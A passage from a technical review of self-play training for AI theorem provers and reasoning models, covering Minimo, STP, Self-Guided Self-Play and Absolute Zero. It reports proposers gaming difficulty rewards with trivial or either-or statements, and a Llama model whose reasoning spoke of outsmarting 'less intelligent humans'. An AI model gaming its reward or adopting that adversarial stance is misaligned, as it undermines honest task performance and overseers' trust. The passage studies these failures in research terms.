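In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) argues that a system with no outside input can master any capability if three conditions hold. Its feedback must be informative and match what an outside observer wants, its experience must be broad enough, and it must have enough capacity and computing power. In Schaul's example, a system tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open in 2024. It starts with Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an empty library of lemmas. It earns 1 point for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection, and it may write and prove lemmas to add to the library. As reusable lemmas accumulate, it would prove more of the collection and eventually the Riemann hypothesis.

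In this system, C contains the target problems and L contains the lemmas the proposer invents. Lean meets most of the feedback condition, as Schaul acknowledges. The system must still meet the breadth condition by continuing to invent lemmas that lead to new results. Schaul sets aside the third condition because he expects computing power to keep growing. But with unlimited computing power, a program that lists all proofs in order of length would also reach every provable theorem, without learning anything. Such a search is infeasible in practice, since 50 symbols can form about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. The practical question is whether learning shortens the search enough, and Schaul's argument cannot answer it because it ignores limits on computing power.

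In the position paper *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) use epiplexity to explain why self-play often stops helping. They argue that the amount of learnable information in the model's own data must rise from one round to the next, and propose three ways to achieve this. Improvements in the solver should carry over to the proposer and the verifier. The model should grow, or think for longer, as its data become richer. The system should look for outside material, such as documents, that is just beyond its current ability.

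Liu and colleagues ran small experiments on programming tasks modeled on those of Zhao and colleagues. Stronger proposers wrote data with more learnable information. As the solver grew, the measured learnable information first rose and then fell, which Liu and colleagues attribute to larger models memorizing the data. It also fluctuated sharply over repeated rounds of self-play. The results fit their account but do not establish the "only" in their title, because they did not build a system in which the measure rises steadily and show that such a system keeps improving. They also note that the measure is new, not yet widely validated, and no substitute for accuracy on tasks.

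Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) test a related measure over a longer run in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. They train a small language model on the problems and answers from one round, then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's text. Over 15 rounds of R-Zero, a self-play system that uses a majority vote as its verifier, this difference reached zero at round 3, accuracy peaked at round 4, and a clear decline began at round 9. They report the same pattern in five other methods.

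A gain of zero therefore gave an early warning, but a positive gain does not prove that the model is learning. If the small model fits the earlier round exactly, the gain equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds, which measures how much their distributions differ, plus the change in entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Random strings would score very highly on both terms. The gain can also be zero when the problems have changed. If one round contains four equally common kinds of problem and the next contains only one of them, the divergence is 2 bits and the entropy falls by 2 bits, so the gain is zero even though the proposer has lost three quarters of its range.

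### A graph of theorems

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, prove that, under certain conditions, a solver keeps proving more theorems. They treat every theorem as a node in a graph. A solver f's success rate on a theorem x is the probability that it writes a correct proof of x. They say that f knows x if this rate is at least p, a fixed threshold between 0 and 1.

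An edge in the graph joins two theorems only if, for every solver in some class, the success rates on the two differ by at most p/2, so neighbours are about equally hard for each of these solvers. Neither theorem has to follow logically from the other.

The loop starts with a collection of theorems whose proofs are known, such as school exercises. Each round then has three steps:

1. The solver trains on the current collection until it knows all but a small fraction ε of it.
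2. The proposer draws theorems from the collection and replaces each with one of its neighbours, chosen at random.
3. The solver attempts these neighbours, and Lean checks the proofs. Theorems with a success rate below p/2 drop out, and the rest become the next collection.

The third step works because a solver that knows x has a success rate of at least p − p/2 = p/2 on any neighbour of x. With p = 0.5, that rate is at least 25 percent, so the chance that 16 attempts all fail is at most about 1 percent. The solver can therefore find its own proofs of the new theorems, and these become its next training examples. Because the proposer repeatedly moves to random neighbours, its path is a random walk on the graph. Unlike a difficulty reward, this loop keeps easy problems and discards only those that are too hard.

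### How fast the solver's knowledge grows

Whether the walk finds many new theorems depends on the shape of the graph. Chen and Li require it to be infinite and well connected. For the simplest random walk, which chooses every neighbour with equal probability, take any finite set of theorems A. Its total degree, deg(A), is the sum of its members' numbers of neighbours, and its boundary, ∂A, is the set of edges that lead out of it. The connectivity condition requires one constant κ such that, for every such set,

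deg(A) ≤ κ |∂A|

This means that a fixed share of the connections from any set must lead outside it, however large the set is.

The condition holds with κ = 3 on an infinite tree in which every theorem has three neighbours. A connected set of n theorems has a total degree of 3n. The n − 1 edges inside the set each count twice towards that total, so 3n − 2(n − 1) = n + 2 edges lead out. The ratio of total degree to outgoing edges is 3n/(n + 2), which is always below 3. A set of the same size in several separate pieces has more edges leading out, so its ratio is lower still.

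It fails on an infinite square grid in which every theorem has four neighbours, because an n-by-n block has a total degree of 4n² but only 4n boundary edges. The ratio of total degree to boundary edges is therefore n, which grows without limit.

| Theorems in the set | Total degree ÷ boundary edges, tree | Total degree ÷ boundary edges, grid |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 ÷ 102 = 2.94 | 400 ÷ 40 = 10 |
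| 10,000 | 30,000 ÷ 10,002 = 3.00 | 40,000 ÷ 400 = 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 ÷ 1,000,002 = 3.00 | 4,000,000 ÷ 4,000 = 1,000 |

On the tree, two of every three moves lead away from the starting point, so after 30 steps the walk is typically about 10 steps out, and 1,536 theorems lie at that distance. On the grid, the walk keeps doubling back, so after 30 steps it is typically only 5 or 6 steps away, and only 61 theorems lie within 5 steps of the start.

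Chen and Li prove that if their conditions hold, the number of theorems the solver knows after t rounds is at least

C × ((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ

The constant C depends on the starting collection. If every theorem has the same number of neighbours and the loop starts from m equally weighted theorems, C is (1 − ε)²m. The result holds with probability at least 1 − (t + 1)δ, where δ is the chance that a given round of training fails.

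The bound grows exponentially if ε is below 1/(2κ²), which for the tree is 1/18, or about 5.6 percent. If the solver fails to learn 1 percent of each collection, the bound grows by 9.9 percent a round and doubles about every seven rounds. At that rate, a solver that starts with 1,000 theorems would know at least 109,000 after 50 rounds. If it fails to learn 6 percent, the bound shrinks each round and no longer guarantees any growth.

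The proof uses a measure of how concentrated the collection is. When all theorems have the same number of neighbours, this measure is the probability that two random draws from the collection give the same theorem. On the tree, each step of the walk multiplies this probability by at most (17/18)², or about 0.89, while discarding failed theorems can raise it by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε)². As the probability falls, the collection spreads over more theorems, and a solver that knows nearly all of a widely spread collection must know many different theorems.

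### Why counting theorems is the wrong goal

A solver could satisfy this theorem without learning much mathematics. Allowing a and b one more digit each gives about 100 times as many true sums of the form a + b = c. A solver that has learned to add can prove all of them, so the number of theorems it has proved can grow exponentially while it practises only addition. In experiments with a proof checker, proposers have drifted toward needlessly complicated statements of this sort.

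Chen and Li therefore propose a second goal, which counts all theorems within τ steps of one the solver knows, rather than only the theorems it knows. Here τ is a small whole number. They interpret this count as the number of theorems the solver could prove by reducing a problem, within τ steps, to one it knows. If the solver knows thousands of nearly identical facts, the sets of theorems near them overlap, so the total stays small.

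The solver's training collection affects this number, so they define a diversity measure for collections. Let P describe one step of the random walk, and let π(x) be the share of time that a very long walk spends at theorem x. For a collection μ, which gives each theorem a probability, the measure is

Div(μ) = 1 / Σₓ (q(x)² / π(x))

where q(x) is the probability of being at x after drawing a theorem from μ and walking τ steps. Here they assume a finite graph, so the maximum is 1, which μ reaches when the walk ends up spread across the whole graph in the proportions π.

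For example, suppose 400 theorems form four groups of 100. Each theorem's neighbours are the other 99 in its group and one counterpart in each of the other three groups. The first collection contains eight theorems from a single group, and the second contains two from each group, with no two of them counterparts. Both have a diversity of 8/400, or 0.02, when no steps are taken. With τ = 1, the first scores 0.26 and the second 0.98. The first collection and its neighbours cover 124 theorems, while the second and its neighbours cover all 400.

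At each theorem, the original proposer chooses among all neighbours with equal probability. The improved proposer instead uses the probabilities that maximize this measure of diversity. It compares where τ-step walks from each pair of neighbours tend to end up. If the destinations overlap heavily, as they do for two neighbours in the same group, those neighbours share probability. A neighbour in another group, whose destinations overlap little with theirs, gets more.

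In the four-group example, the original proposer leaves its group with probability 3/102, or about once every 34 rounds. The improved proposer leaves with probability close to 3/4, so after one move it is about equally likely to be in any of the four groups. For regular graphs of this kind, where each group has M theorems and r neighbouring groups, Chen and Li prove that the number of rounds sufficient to cover the graph falls by a factor of order M/r², so the gain is large only when M is much larger than r². They believe the same idea works on less regular clustered graphs but do not prove it.

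The overlaps are hard to compute exactly because the number of possible destinations grows quickly with τ. The proposed solution is to train a second model that assigns each theorem a list of numbers, so that theorems reached by separate walks from the same starting point get similar lists and unrelated theorems do not. If the model learns this perfectly, multiplying two theorems' lists entry by entry and adding the products gives exactly the overlap the proposer needs. Walks with no steps give no information about the groups, but if τ is too large, walks from any theorem can end up anywhere and all theorems look alike.

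### Assumptions without tests on real solvers

Chen and Li ran no experiments in their paper, so they did not test any of their assumptions on a trained solver. The assumption of a starting collection is the easiest to accept, because pretrained models can already prove many simple theorems.

The training assumption is much more demanding. In every round, the solver must learn all but a fraction ε of its collection from a fixed number of examples, even as the collection spreads over exponentially more theorems. Statistical learning theory supports this for a suitable class of solvers, because the examples come from the same collection that the solver must learn. But a real network has a fixed size, which Liu and colleagues argue is one reason self-play stalls. If ε rises past 1/(2κ²), growth is no longer guaranteed.

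Two theorems share an edge only if every solver in the class finds them about equally hard, so the edges also depend on which solvers the class includes. If it includes a network that has memorized a proof of x and cannot prove y, there is no edge between x and y. A broader class makes the training assumption easier to satisfy but leaves fewer edges. The proof requires similar difficulty only for the solvers that training produces, so a weaker condition covering just those solvers would be enough. Even that condition could fail, since Prakash and Buvanesh's models learned to solve small path-finding puzzles with shortcuts that did not work on larger ones.

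The proposer also needs a way to list a theorem's neighbours. A language model can write variations on a theorem, but it cannot predict which ones will be about equally hard for the solver. Chen and Li give one worked example, from arithmetic modulo a large prime. Each theorem states that some power of a fixed number g equals a given number h, and its proof is the exponent. Multiplying h by g raises the exponent by 1, so a solver that can find one exponent can find the next with little extra work. They call it conceivable that real solvers would use this shortcut.

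The example illustrates neighbours but fails the connectivity condition, because its theorems form a ring in which each has two neighbours. A run of n consecutive theorems has a total degree of 2n and only two boundary edges, so the ratio is n, as on the grid. Starting from one theorem, the proposer could add at most two new ones per round. It is unknown whether the graph for ordinary mathematics is more like the tree or the ring, and the answer may differ between subjects.

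Chen and Li name two further limitations. Their proposer does not adapt to the current solver, although the systems that inspired the theory reward proposers for doing so. It also changes one theorem at a time, so it cannot combine a proof that X implies Y with a proof that Y implies Z to propose that X implies Z.

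## Experiments with a proof checker

Chen and Li modelled a proposer that moves outward from theorems the solver can already prove. Researchers at Stanford University have built three systems that train a real proposer and solver together, with a proof checker as the verifier. The earliest starts from axioms and random parameters. The next starts from a model that already writes Lean proofs, and the latest invents problems aimed at a fixed list of theorems that the solver cannot yet prove.

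### Learning from axioms alone

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) tests the axioms-only version of the proposal on a small scale. Its system, Minimo, uses a single language model of about 8.45 million parameters to write conjectures, suggest proof steps and estimate whether a partial proof is worth pursuing. The model starts with random parameters and receives no human-written mathematics apart from the axioms.

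Minimo was run separately on three subjects: propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies"), the arithmetic of the natural numbers, and groups, which are sets with an invertible operation, such as the integers under addition. The axioms are written in Peano, a small formal language with its own checker. Peano offers a finite list of possible steps at each point in a proof, so even a random model can search. Laurent and Platzer's objection that infinitely many possible actions make random exploration hopeless therefore does not apply.

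A random model would write gibberish if it could choose any symbol, so Minimo uses constrained decoding. Before the model writes each symbol, a program works out which symbols could still lead to a well-formed statement, and the model chooses among those. The program relies on types. In arithmetic, 0 has the type "natural number", the function s turns a natural number into the next one, and an equation between two natural numbers has the type "proposition". If the model has written "0 =", a natural number must come next, so the program allows 0, s, + and ×, but not a second equals sign. If the model picks s, it must then supply a natural number for s to act on, and it might finish with 0 = s(0), meaning that 0 equals 1. This is false, but it is well formed, so a solver can try to prove it. The program gives up on a conjecture after 150 symbols, which happens less than 10 percent of the time.

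The solver then looks for a proof with a tree search like AlphaZero's. When the search finds a proof, Minimo measures difficulty by the probability that the current model would have chosen exactly those steps, rather than by the solve rate. It labels a proved statement hard if its proof is among the least likely 10 percent, trivial if it is among the most likely 50 percent, and easy otherwise. The proposer trains on these labeled statements so that it can later produce a conjecture of a requested difficulty.

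At first, the solver proves only 10 to 20 percent of the conjectures. Failed searches still derive true statements, and Poesia and colleagues use hindsight relabelling to learn from them. If the model proposes 2 + 1 = 0, no proof exists, but by applying the axioms the search may arrive at 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo then treats the steps that led there as a proof of that statement. It deletes irrelevant steps and skips statements it has already collected, since otherwise facts such as 0 = 0 would dominate the data. The solver trains on the proof, and the proposer trains on the statement as an example of a true conjecture with a known difficulty. One search can yield hundreds of new statements. Relabelling gives failed proof searches some of the same training value as lost games in Go, though the solver was not trying to prove the theorems they yield.

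Each run had five rounds of 200 conjectures. To check whether the conjectures were getting harder, Poesia and colleagues saved the model after every round and scored the proofs from all rounds with each saved model. In all three subjects, the untrained model gave lower and lower probabilities to the proofs from later rounds, so the conjectures became harder by a fixed standard. Later models also gave higher probabilities to the proofs of new conjectures than earlier models did, although the gains shrank in the last rounds.

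Without relabelling, the proposer shifted to easy statements. In arithmetic it mostly added needless assumptions to conclusions such as 0 = 0, and the share of conjectures that the solver proved rose sharply. A rising success rate on self-posed problems can therefore be a sign that the proposer has collapsed to trivial ones.

The models also got better at proving theorems that people had chosen. Poesia and colleagues tested them on basic results from Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* and on ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to use Lean, and success rose over the rounds on both. Only the final arithmetic model proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1. The axioms define addition by recursion on the second number, so the solver had to choose induction on m and then rewrite the equation several times. Its proof of the induction step took 12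 steps, compared with 7 in a human-written proof.

These are first exercises, and Poesia and colleagues explain why Minimo would struggle to go much further. The solver's library never grows, so every proof must start from the axioms. If each of 20 results uses the one before it twice, they take 20 short proofs with lemmas, but without lemmas the last proof contains 2¹⁹ copies of the first, more than half a million. Without a growing library, a proposer can make a conjecture harder mainly by making it longer, as Minimo's usually did. Mathematicians instead build up definitions and lemmas that let them state a deep result in a few words. Schaul's imagined system has such a library, but adding one to Minimo would lengthen Peano's list of possible steps and make it slow to compute.

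### Starting from a trained prover

Dong and Ma gave up starting from axioms alone and worked at a larger scale. Their system, STP, was built on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a language model that DeepSeek had already trained on Lean proofs. They first taught it to act as a proposer, using Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written mathematics. From each file they took a lemma and two later theorems whose proofs both use it. Given the lemma and the first theorem, the model learned to write the second. The proposer therefore began by imitating how people move from one theorem to a related one.

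In self-play, the solver attempts the unproved statements in a dataset and up to an equal number of new conjectures, with 32 attempts at each. As described earlier, the proposer builds each conjecture from a theorem the solver has already proved and a lemma from its proof. Dong and Ma then decide which conjectures the proposer should train on:

1. They keep a conjecture if the solver proved it in at least one but no more than a quarter of its attempts, using the lemma the proposer was given.
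2. They divide the length of the shortest proof by the length of the statement and remove the fifth of the conjectures with the lowest ratio. This elegance filter catches long, cluttered statements with short proofs.
3. They reweight the rest so that their topics match those of the unproved statements in the dataset.

The reweighting was added because the proposer had collapsed in early experiments. After several rounds it wrote mostly algebraic manipulations, even when it started from a theorem in number theory. The reweighting matches each unproved statement in the dataset to the most similar conjecture, based on the model's internal representations, and adds weight to that conjecture. Suppose the dataset has six unproved inequalities and four unproved statements in number theory, while the proposer has written nine inequalities and one statement in number theory. The number theory conjecture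 gets a weight of 4, and the nine inequalities share a weight of 6. A cap limits how much weight any one conjecture can get.

The solver trains on correct proofs from the last three rounds, excluding proofs of problems that it solves at least half the time. Training gives more weight to short proofs and to proofs that Lean can check quickly. Because the solver may forget older skills, Dong and Ma periodically retrain the starting model on every correct proof found so far.

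### What the invented problems contributed

The main experiment ran for 48 rounds and produced 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. Each of Minimo's runs had produced 1,000 conjectures. The dataset was LeanWorkbook, which contains about 89,000 statements, most at high-school competition level, that a model had translated into Lean. STP proved 28.5 percent of them, compared with 13.2 percent for Wu and colleagues' expert iteration. From a hand check of 20 unproved statements, Dong and Ma estimated that between 38.7 and 68.5 percent of the statements in LeanWorkbook are provable, which would mean STP had proved between about two fifths and three quarters of those.

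The doubling from 13.2 percent is not a clean test of self-play, because Wu and colleagues started from a different model. Dong and Ma made a fairer comparison by running expert iteration from the same starting model as STP, with the same number of proof attempts per round. Half of STP's attempts went to invented problems, so it tried each LeanWorkbook statement 32 times a round, while expert iteration tried each one 64 times. STP still proved more of the statements, so practising on invented problems helped more than doubling the attempts on the real ones.

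They repeated the comparison with the proof checker Isabelle and Llemma, a general mathematical model. At two points in a 58-round run, they copied the model and continued with either expert iteration or plain sampling, which generates more proofs without training. STP pulled ahead of both methods each time.

LeanWorkbook was part of the training, so other benchmarks are a better test of whether the solver learned something general. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on miniF2F-test, which has 244 high-school competition problems, and ProofNet-test, which has university-level problems.

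| Model | miniF2F, 128 attempts | miniF2F, 3,200 attempts | ProofNet, 128 attempts | ProofNet, 3,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.4 | 53.3 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Starting model after DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning | 51.6 | 54.9 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| STP trained on LeanWorkbook only | 57.2 | 61.1 | 18.0 | 23.1 |
| STP with the benchmarks' practice problems added | 61.2 | 65.0 | 19.5 | 23.9 |

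Self-play clearly helped on high-school problems but helped much less on university ones. Part of the gain came from practice problems that resemble the test, and Dong and Ma weighted these problems heavily in the second half of training. On PutnamBench, a set of 644 problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, STP solved 8, and the previous best was 6.

To measure the direct value of the invented problems, Dong and Ma retrained the starting model at the end of self-play on the correct proofs, with and without those of invented problems. Leaving out the proofs of invented problems lowered the score at 128 attempts from 61.2 to 58.3 percent on miniF2F-test and from 19.5 to 17.4 percent on ProofNet-test. This removed less than half of the improvement over the starting model on miniF2F-test, but more than half on ProofNet-test. The experiment somewhat understates the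 value of self-play, since the solver might not have found many of the remaining proofs without practicing on invented problems.

### How far provers have moved since

STP's scores were the best for a model that writes each proof in one go, but later systems score much higher. ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved 243 of the 244 problems in miniF2F-test, according to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026). On PutnamBench, which now has 672 problems, *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems with perfect scores. The paper's own system proved 670 problems at an average of 17 cents each, counting failed attempts, using a freely downloadable model with no special training for the task. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) describes a system that solved all 672 in August 2026, at about $74 each. That system also found errors in the Lean versions of 28 problems,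 and the benchmark's maintainers accepted the corrections.

These systems test steps in Lean and revise their proofs many times. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison with STP because its models write whole proofs without revising them. The larger model scored 93.0 percent on miniF2F-test and solved 93 problems on PutnamBench. The smaller one, with 4 billion parameters, scored 86.1 percent on miniF2F-test with only 32 attempts per problem. The models trained on human problems that a model had translated into Lean and on variants written by other language models, and no proposer learned from the solver's results. Some of the progress may reflect familiarity with the benchmark, since every prover Leang and colleagues tested did worse on altered versions of the miniF2F problems.

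The newer provers differ from STP in model size, training data and search, so their scores do not show whether self-play helps. STP's comparison with expert iteration is still the useful evidence, because both methods started from the same model.

### Aiming at unsolved problems

STP begins each conjecture from a theorem the solver has already proved. In Self-Guided Self-Play, a method by Bailey and colleagues, including Dong and Ma, the proposer instead receives a target problem the solver has never proved and writes an easier problem that should help with it. The method aims to solve as many problems as possible from a fixed list, given a lot of computation, which is a narrower goal than STP's.

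The list began as a large set of Lean statements that a model had translated from problems ranging from grade school to university. The researchers used STP's solver and a stronger prover, Kimina-Prover, to remove easy problems. They also removed any problem whose negation Kimina-Prover could prove. From the rest they drew 5,000 at random, then used a general language model, GPT-5 mini, to discard those that looked impossible. This left 3,323 target problems.

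All three roles in the system start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for Lean. The third role, the Guide, reads a target and the problem that the proposer wrote for it, and rates the new problem on three scales. Relevance runs from 0 to 5, with 5 for a problem that would make the target much easier. Complexity runs from 0, for a single clear conclusion, to 4, for a tangle of largely unrelated alternatives. Redundancy is 1 if the problem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. The Guide's score is

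relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 8. If complexity is 3 or 4, the score is 0 whatever the other ratings. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty reward, with the cutoffs described earlier.

### One theorem through a round

Bailey and colleagues show a target about the side lengths of a triangle for which the proposer added an assumption about the order of the sides. A classic inequality shows why this helps. The attempt counts and ratings below are invented for illustration. Suppose the target is to prove that the sides a, b and c of any triangle satisfy

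a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc

The solver makes eight attempts and all fail. Meanwhile, the proposer has written the same inequality with the extra assumption that a ≥ b ≥ c. Moving everything to one side turns this into

(a − b)(a(a − c) − b(b − c)) + c(a − c)(b − c) ≥ 0

With the sides in order, no factor can be negative, so the claim follows. Two of the solver's eight attempts at the easier problem find an argument like this, so s is 0.25. The Guide scores the problem 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 for its relevance, simple conclusion and lack of redundant assumptions. The proposer's reward is (1 − 0.25) × 7 = 5.25. The table compares this reward with those for other problems the proposer could have written.

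| Proposed problem | Successes in 8 attempts | 1 − s | Guide's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target with a ≥ b ≥ c assumed | 2 | 0.75 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5.25 |
| A tidy inequality with no connection to the target | 1 | 0.875 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3.5 |
| "Either the target holds, or one of four unrelated claims does" | 1 | 0.875 | 0, too complex | 0 |
| The target with its variables renamed | 0 | no reward | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 |

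The renamed target scores zero because the solver cannot prove the target, with or without the renaming. The unrelated inequality still scores two thirds as much as the useful problem because the formula gives up to 3 of its 8 points for neat wording alone.

At the end of the round, training makes the two correct proofs more likely. The solver learns only from correct proofs of problems it solves at most half the time, so the target contributes nothing yet. The proposer trains on its rewards, rescaled so that the lowest in the round becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In the next round, the solver attempts the target again without seeing the easier problem or its proof, so the easier problem can help only through the solver's changed parameters. Even if the solver has learned to prove the ordered case, it still has to notice that swapping the letters leaves the inequality unchanged, so that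 the ordered case covers all the others. Once it proves the ordered case easily, that problem falls into the easiest 30 percent and stops earning a reward, which pushes the proposer towards harder problems.

### Results after 200 rounds

Bailey and colleagues count a target as solved once the solver has proved it in any round, and they compare the system with reinforcement learning on the targets alone. To estimate where each method would end up, they fit this curve to the share of targets solved:

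R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here C is the number of proof attempts so far, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the share the curve approaches if training goes on forever. M is the number of attempts needed to reach half of the eventual gain, and B sets how abruptly the gain occurs. For Self-Guided Self-Play, the estimate of A was 67.1 percent, about 7 points above the estimate for plain reinforcement learning. The system passed plain reinforcement learning's estimated limit after fewer than 80 of its 200 rounds.

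Self-play's measured lead is smaller than the estimated 7 points. Plain reinforcement learning left 1,346 targets unsolved after 4 million attempts, and self-play solved almost 10 percent of these, or about 130, in 8 million attempts. Even if self-play also solved every target that plain reinforcement learning had solved, it reached at most about 63.5 percent, against 59.5 percent for plain reinforcement learning. The rest of the estimated lead is a forecast from fitted curves. Bailey and colleagues found these curves fairly stable when they left out some of the data, but they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points.

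After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had solved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model about a hundred times larger, solves in four attempts at each. However, the small model makes 1,600 attempts at every target over 200 rounds and trains on its successes, while the large one gets no such training. Long training on a particular list can therefore make up for a great deal of model size on that list. It does not make the small model a better prover in general, and Bailey and colleagues did not test it on other benchmarks.

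They also ran STP's published code on the same targets. Self-Guided Self-Play overtook it after about a million attempts and stayed ahead.

To see whether the invented problems helped with the targets they were written for, Bailey and colleagues looked at the last 300 targets the solver proved and the problems the proposer had written for each. As the solver got closer to proving a target, it was more often able to train on the problems written for that target. This would happen if those problems were useful intermediate steps, but also if the solver was getting better at everything.

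### Removing one part at a time

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that removed or changed one part of the system.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full system | estimated limit of 67.1 percent |
| No Guide | estimated limit of 65.5 percent; behind the full system throughout |
| Proposer sees targets but does not train | worse than without the Guide, better than plain reinforcement learning |
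| Proposer does not see targets, no Guide | no better than plain reinforcement learning |
| Different training method for the solver | no better than that method without self-play |

The largest effect comes from showing the proposer the targets. When Bailey and colleagues asked it for an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics and rewarded it only for difficulty, it learned to write many problems that the solver could sometimes prove, but training on them did not help the solver prove the targets. The version without the Guide uses the same reward but shows the proposer a target, and it did much better. Most of the gain over plain reinforcement learning therefore depends on aiming the problems at something. They can also be aimed without starting from unsolved problems. *CompassPlay* reuses the same 3,323 targets but, like STP, builds new problems from theorems the solver has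 already proved.

The Guide added 1.6 points to the estimated limit, only a little more than the uncertainty in the fit, but it greatly changed the problems. Without the Guide, after about 4 million attempts, the proposer began to write long statements with either-or conclusions. These eventually made up more than 80 percent of its output, compared with less than 10 percent of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver had more problems to train on than in the full system, yet it solved fewer targets.

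The difficulty reward favors statements with either-or conclusions. A proposer earns most from a true statement that the solver rarely proves, and the main risk is that a hard-looking statement turns out to be false. An either-or conclusion lowers that risk because only one of its parts has to be true. If five independent claims each have an even chance of being true, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one is. The solver still has to work out which one to prove, which makes the problem hard but teaches little about the target.

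Leaving the proposer untrained avoids this drift, and DeepMind's AlphaProof does this when it produces variants of a single hard problem. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, however, the solver soon mastered the problems that the fixed proposer tended to write. Useful problems became scarce, and the method reverted to plain reinforcement learning.

The last experiment changed how the solver learns. Bailey and colleagues tried CISPO, a recent version of the usual method, which subtracts a group's average reward from each attempt's reward. CISPO made the solver's outputs much less varied, so its eight attempts at a problem tended to succeed or fail together. Solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, where the proposer gets no reward, and the proposer stopped learning. Self-play with CISPO performed about as well as CISPO alone, the weakest of the three methods they tried without self-play. Training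 only on correct proofs of the harder problems kept the solver's attempts varied enough for the proposer to learn.

### What people still supply

The system invents its practice problems, but its targets come from problems that people wrote for students and competitions, which other models translated and filtered. The starting model had large-scale training in Lean before self-play began. Bailey and colleagues also had to step in when training went wrong. For example, they gave no reward to proofs that used one particular Lean command, because the solver kept getting stuck in infinite loops when using it.

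The Guide depends on people most directly. The starting model gave a readable rating only 54.7 percent of the time because it followed instructions poorly, so Bailey and colleagues trained it on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini. They also wrote the Guide's instructions by hand. During a long trial run, they looked for flaws in the proposer's problems and told the Guide to mark down problems that had them. The final instructions explicitly describe either-or conclusions and give the worst of them a score of zero.

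Bailey and colleagues did not test the Guide's relevance and complexity ratings separately. Their experiment without the Guide removed both. The rule against tangled conclusions may account for most of the Guide's benefit, in which case a short program that counted the alternatives in a statement might have done nearly as well. This weakens the evidence for their main hypothesis, that a language model can judge whether an easier problem will help with a harder one.

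The Guide also stays fixed while the other two roles learn. Bailey and colleagues expect this to become a problem with the hardest targets, because the kind of intermediate problem that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide too, by rewarding it for giving high ratings to problems whose targets the solver proved soon afterwards.

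## Experiments without a proof checker

Lean can check only statements and proofs written in its own language, but most mathematics, including most benchmarks for language models, is written in ordinary language. Several research groups have therefore tried self-play with other verifiers. They run a program, take a vote among the solver's own answers, train another model to grade the answers, or have the model play games whose rules determine the winner. These systems all start from a pretrained language model, so they test the practice version of the proposal.

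### Running a program

Zhao and colleagues' system, Absolute Zero, trains on short Python programs and never poses an ordinary mathematics problem. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to supply whichever is missing. For example, a program that adds up the even numbers in a list returns 6 for the input [1, 2, 4].

- In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input [1, 2, 4] and predicts the output.
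- In an abduction task, the solver sees the program and the output 6 and looks for an input that produces it. The verifier runs the program on the solver's input, so [6] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 4].
- In an induction task, the solver sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program. The verifier also tests it on pairs that the solver has not seen.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output, so the proposer doesn't need to know the answer. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky modules or give different outputs on two runs. For induction, the proposer takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and the description. The proposer earns the difficulty reward, and the solver earns 1 for a right answer. Self-play began from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

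For these tasks, running the program is almost as strict a check as Lean. The proposer cannot pose a false statement, because the right output is whatever Python returns. An induction answer can pass the hidden tests and still fail on other inputs. The larger limitation is that one run shows what a program does with one input, whereas a theorem usually covers infinitely many cases. The reward depends on the answer and its format, not on the reasoning. A Llama model trained this way wrote in its reasoning that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and Zhao and colleagues call for work on safer training.

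Zhao and colleagues tested the solver on six mathematics benchmarks, mostly of competition problems. Practice on programs raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters, from 27.5 to 38.4 percent. A version specialized for code rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent. Zhao and colleagues compare these gains of 10.9 and 15.2 points with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models trained on human-written programming problems.

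That contrast exaggerates the difference. Four of the six comparison models started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored 37.0 percent and had less room to improve. The two that started from the code version gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far below 15.2. Self-play also brought the untuned model only slightly past the developers' tuned version. Two models trained from the same untuned model on 8,500 and 57,000 human-written mathematics problems scored 38.5 and 41.6 percent. Self-play on programs roughly matched the 38.5 percent without using any mathematics problems.

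Despite its name, Absolute Zero depended heavily on the pretrained model it started from. The code version began behind the general model in mathematics and finished ahead, so its training on human-written code seems to have helped. Larger code models gained more: 7.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 22.8 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B rose from only 3.4 percent to 6.8 percent with the same method. People also chose the three task types, and all three contributed. With deduction alone, the general model scored 32.0 percent instead of 38.4.

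### Voting on the answer

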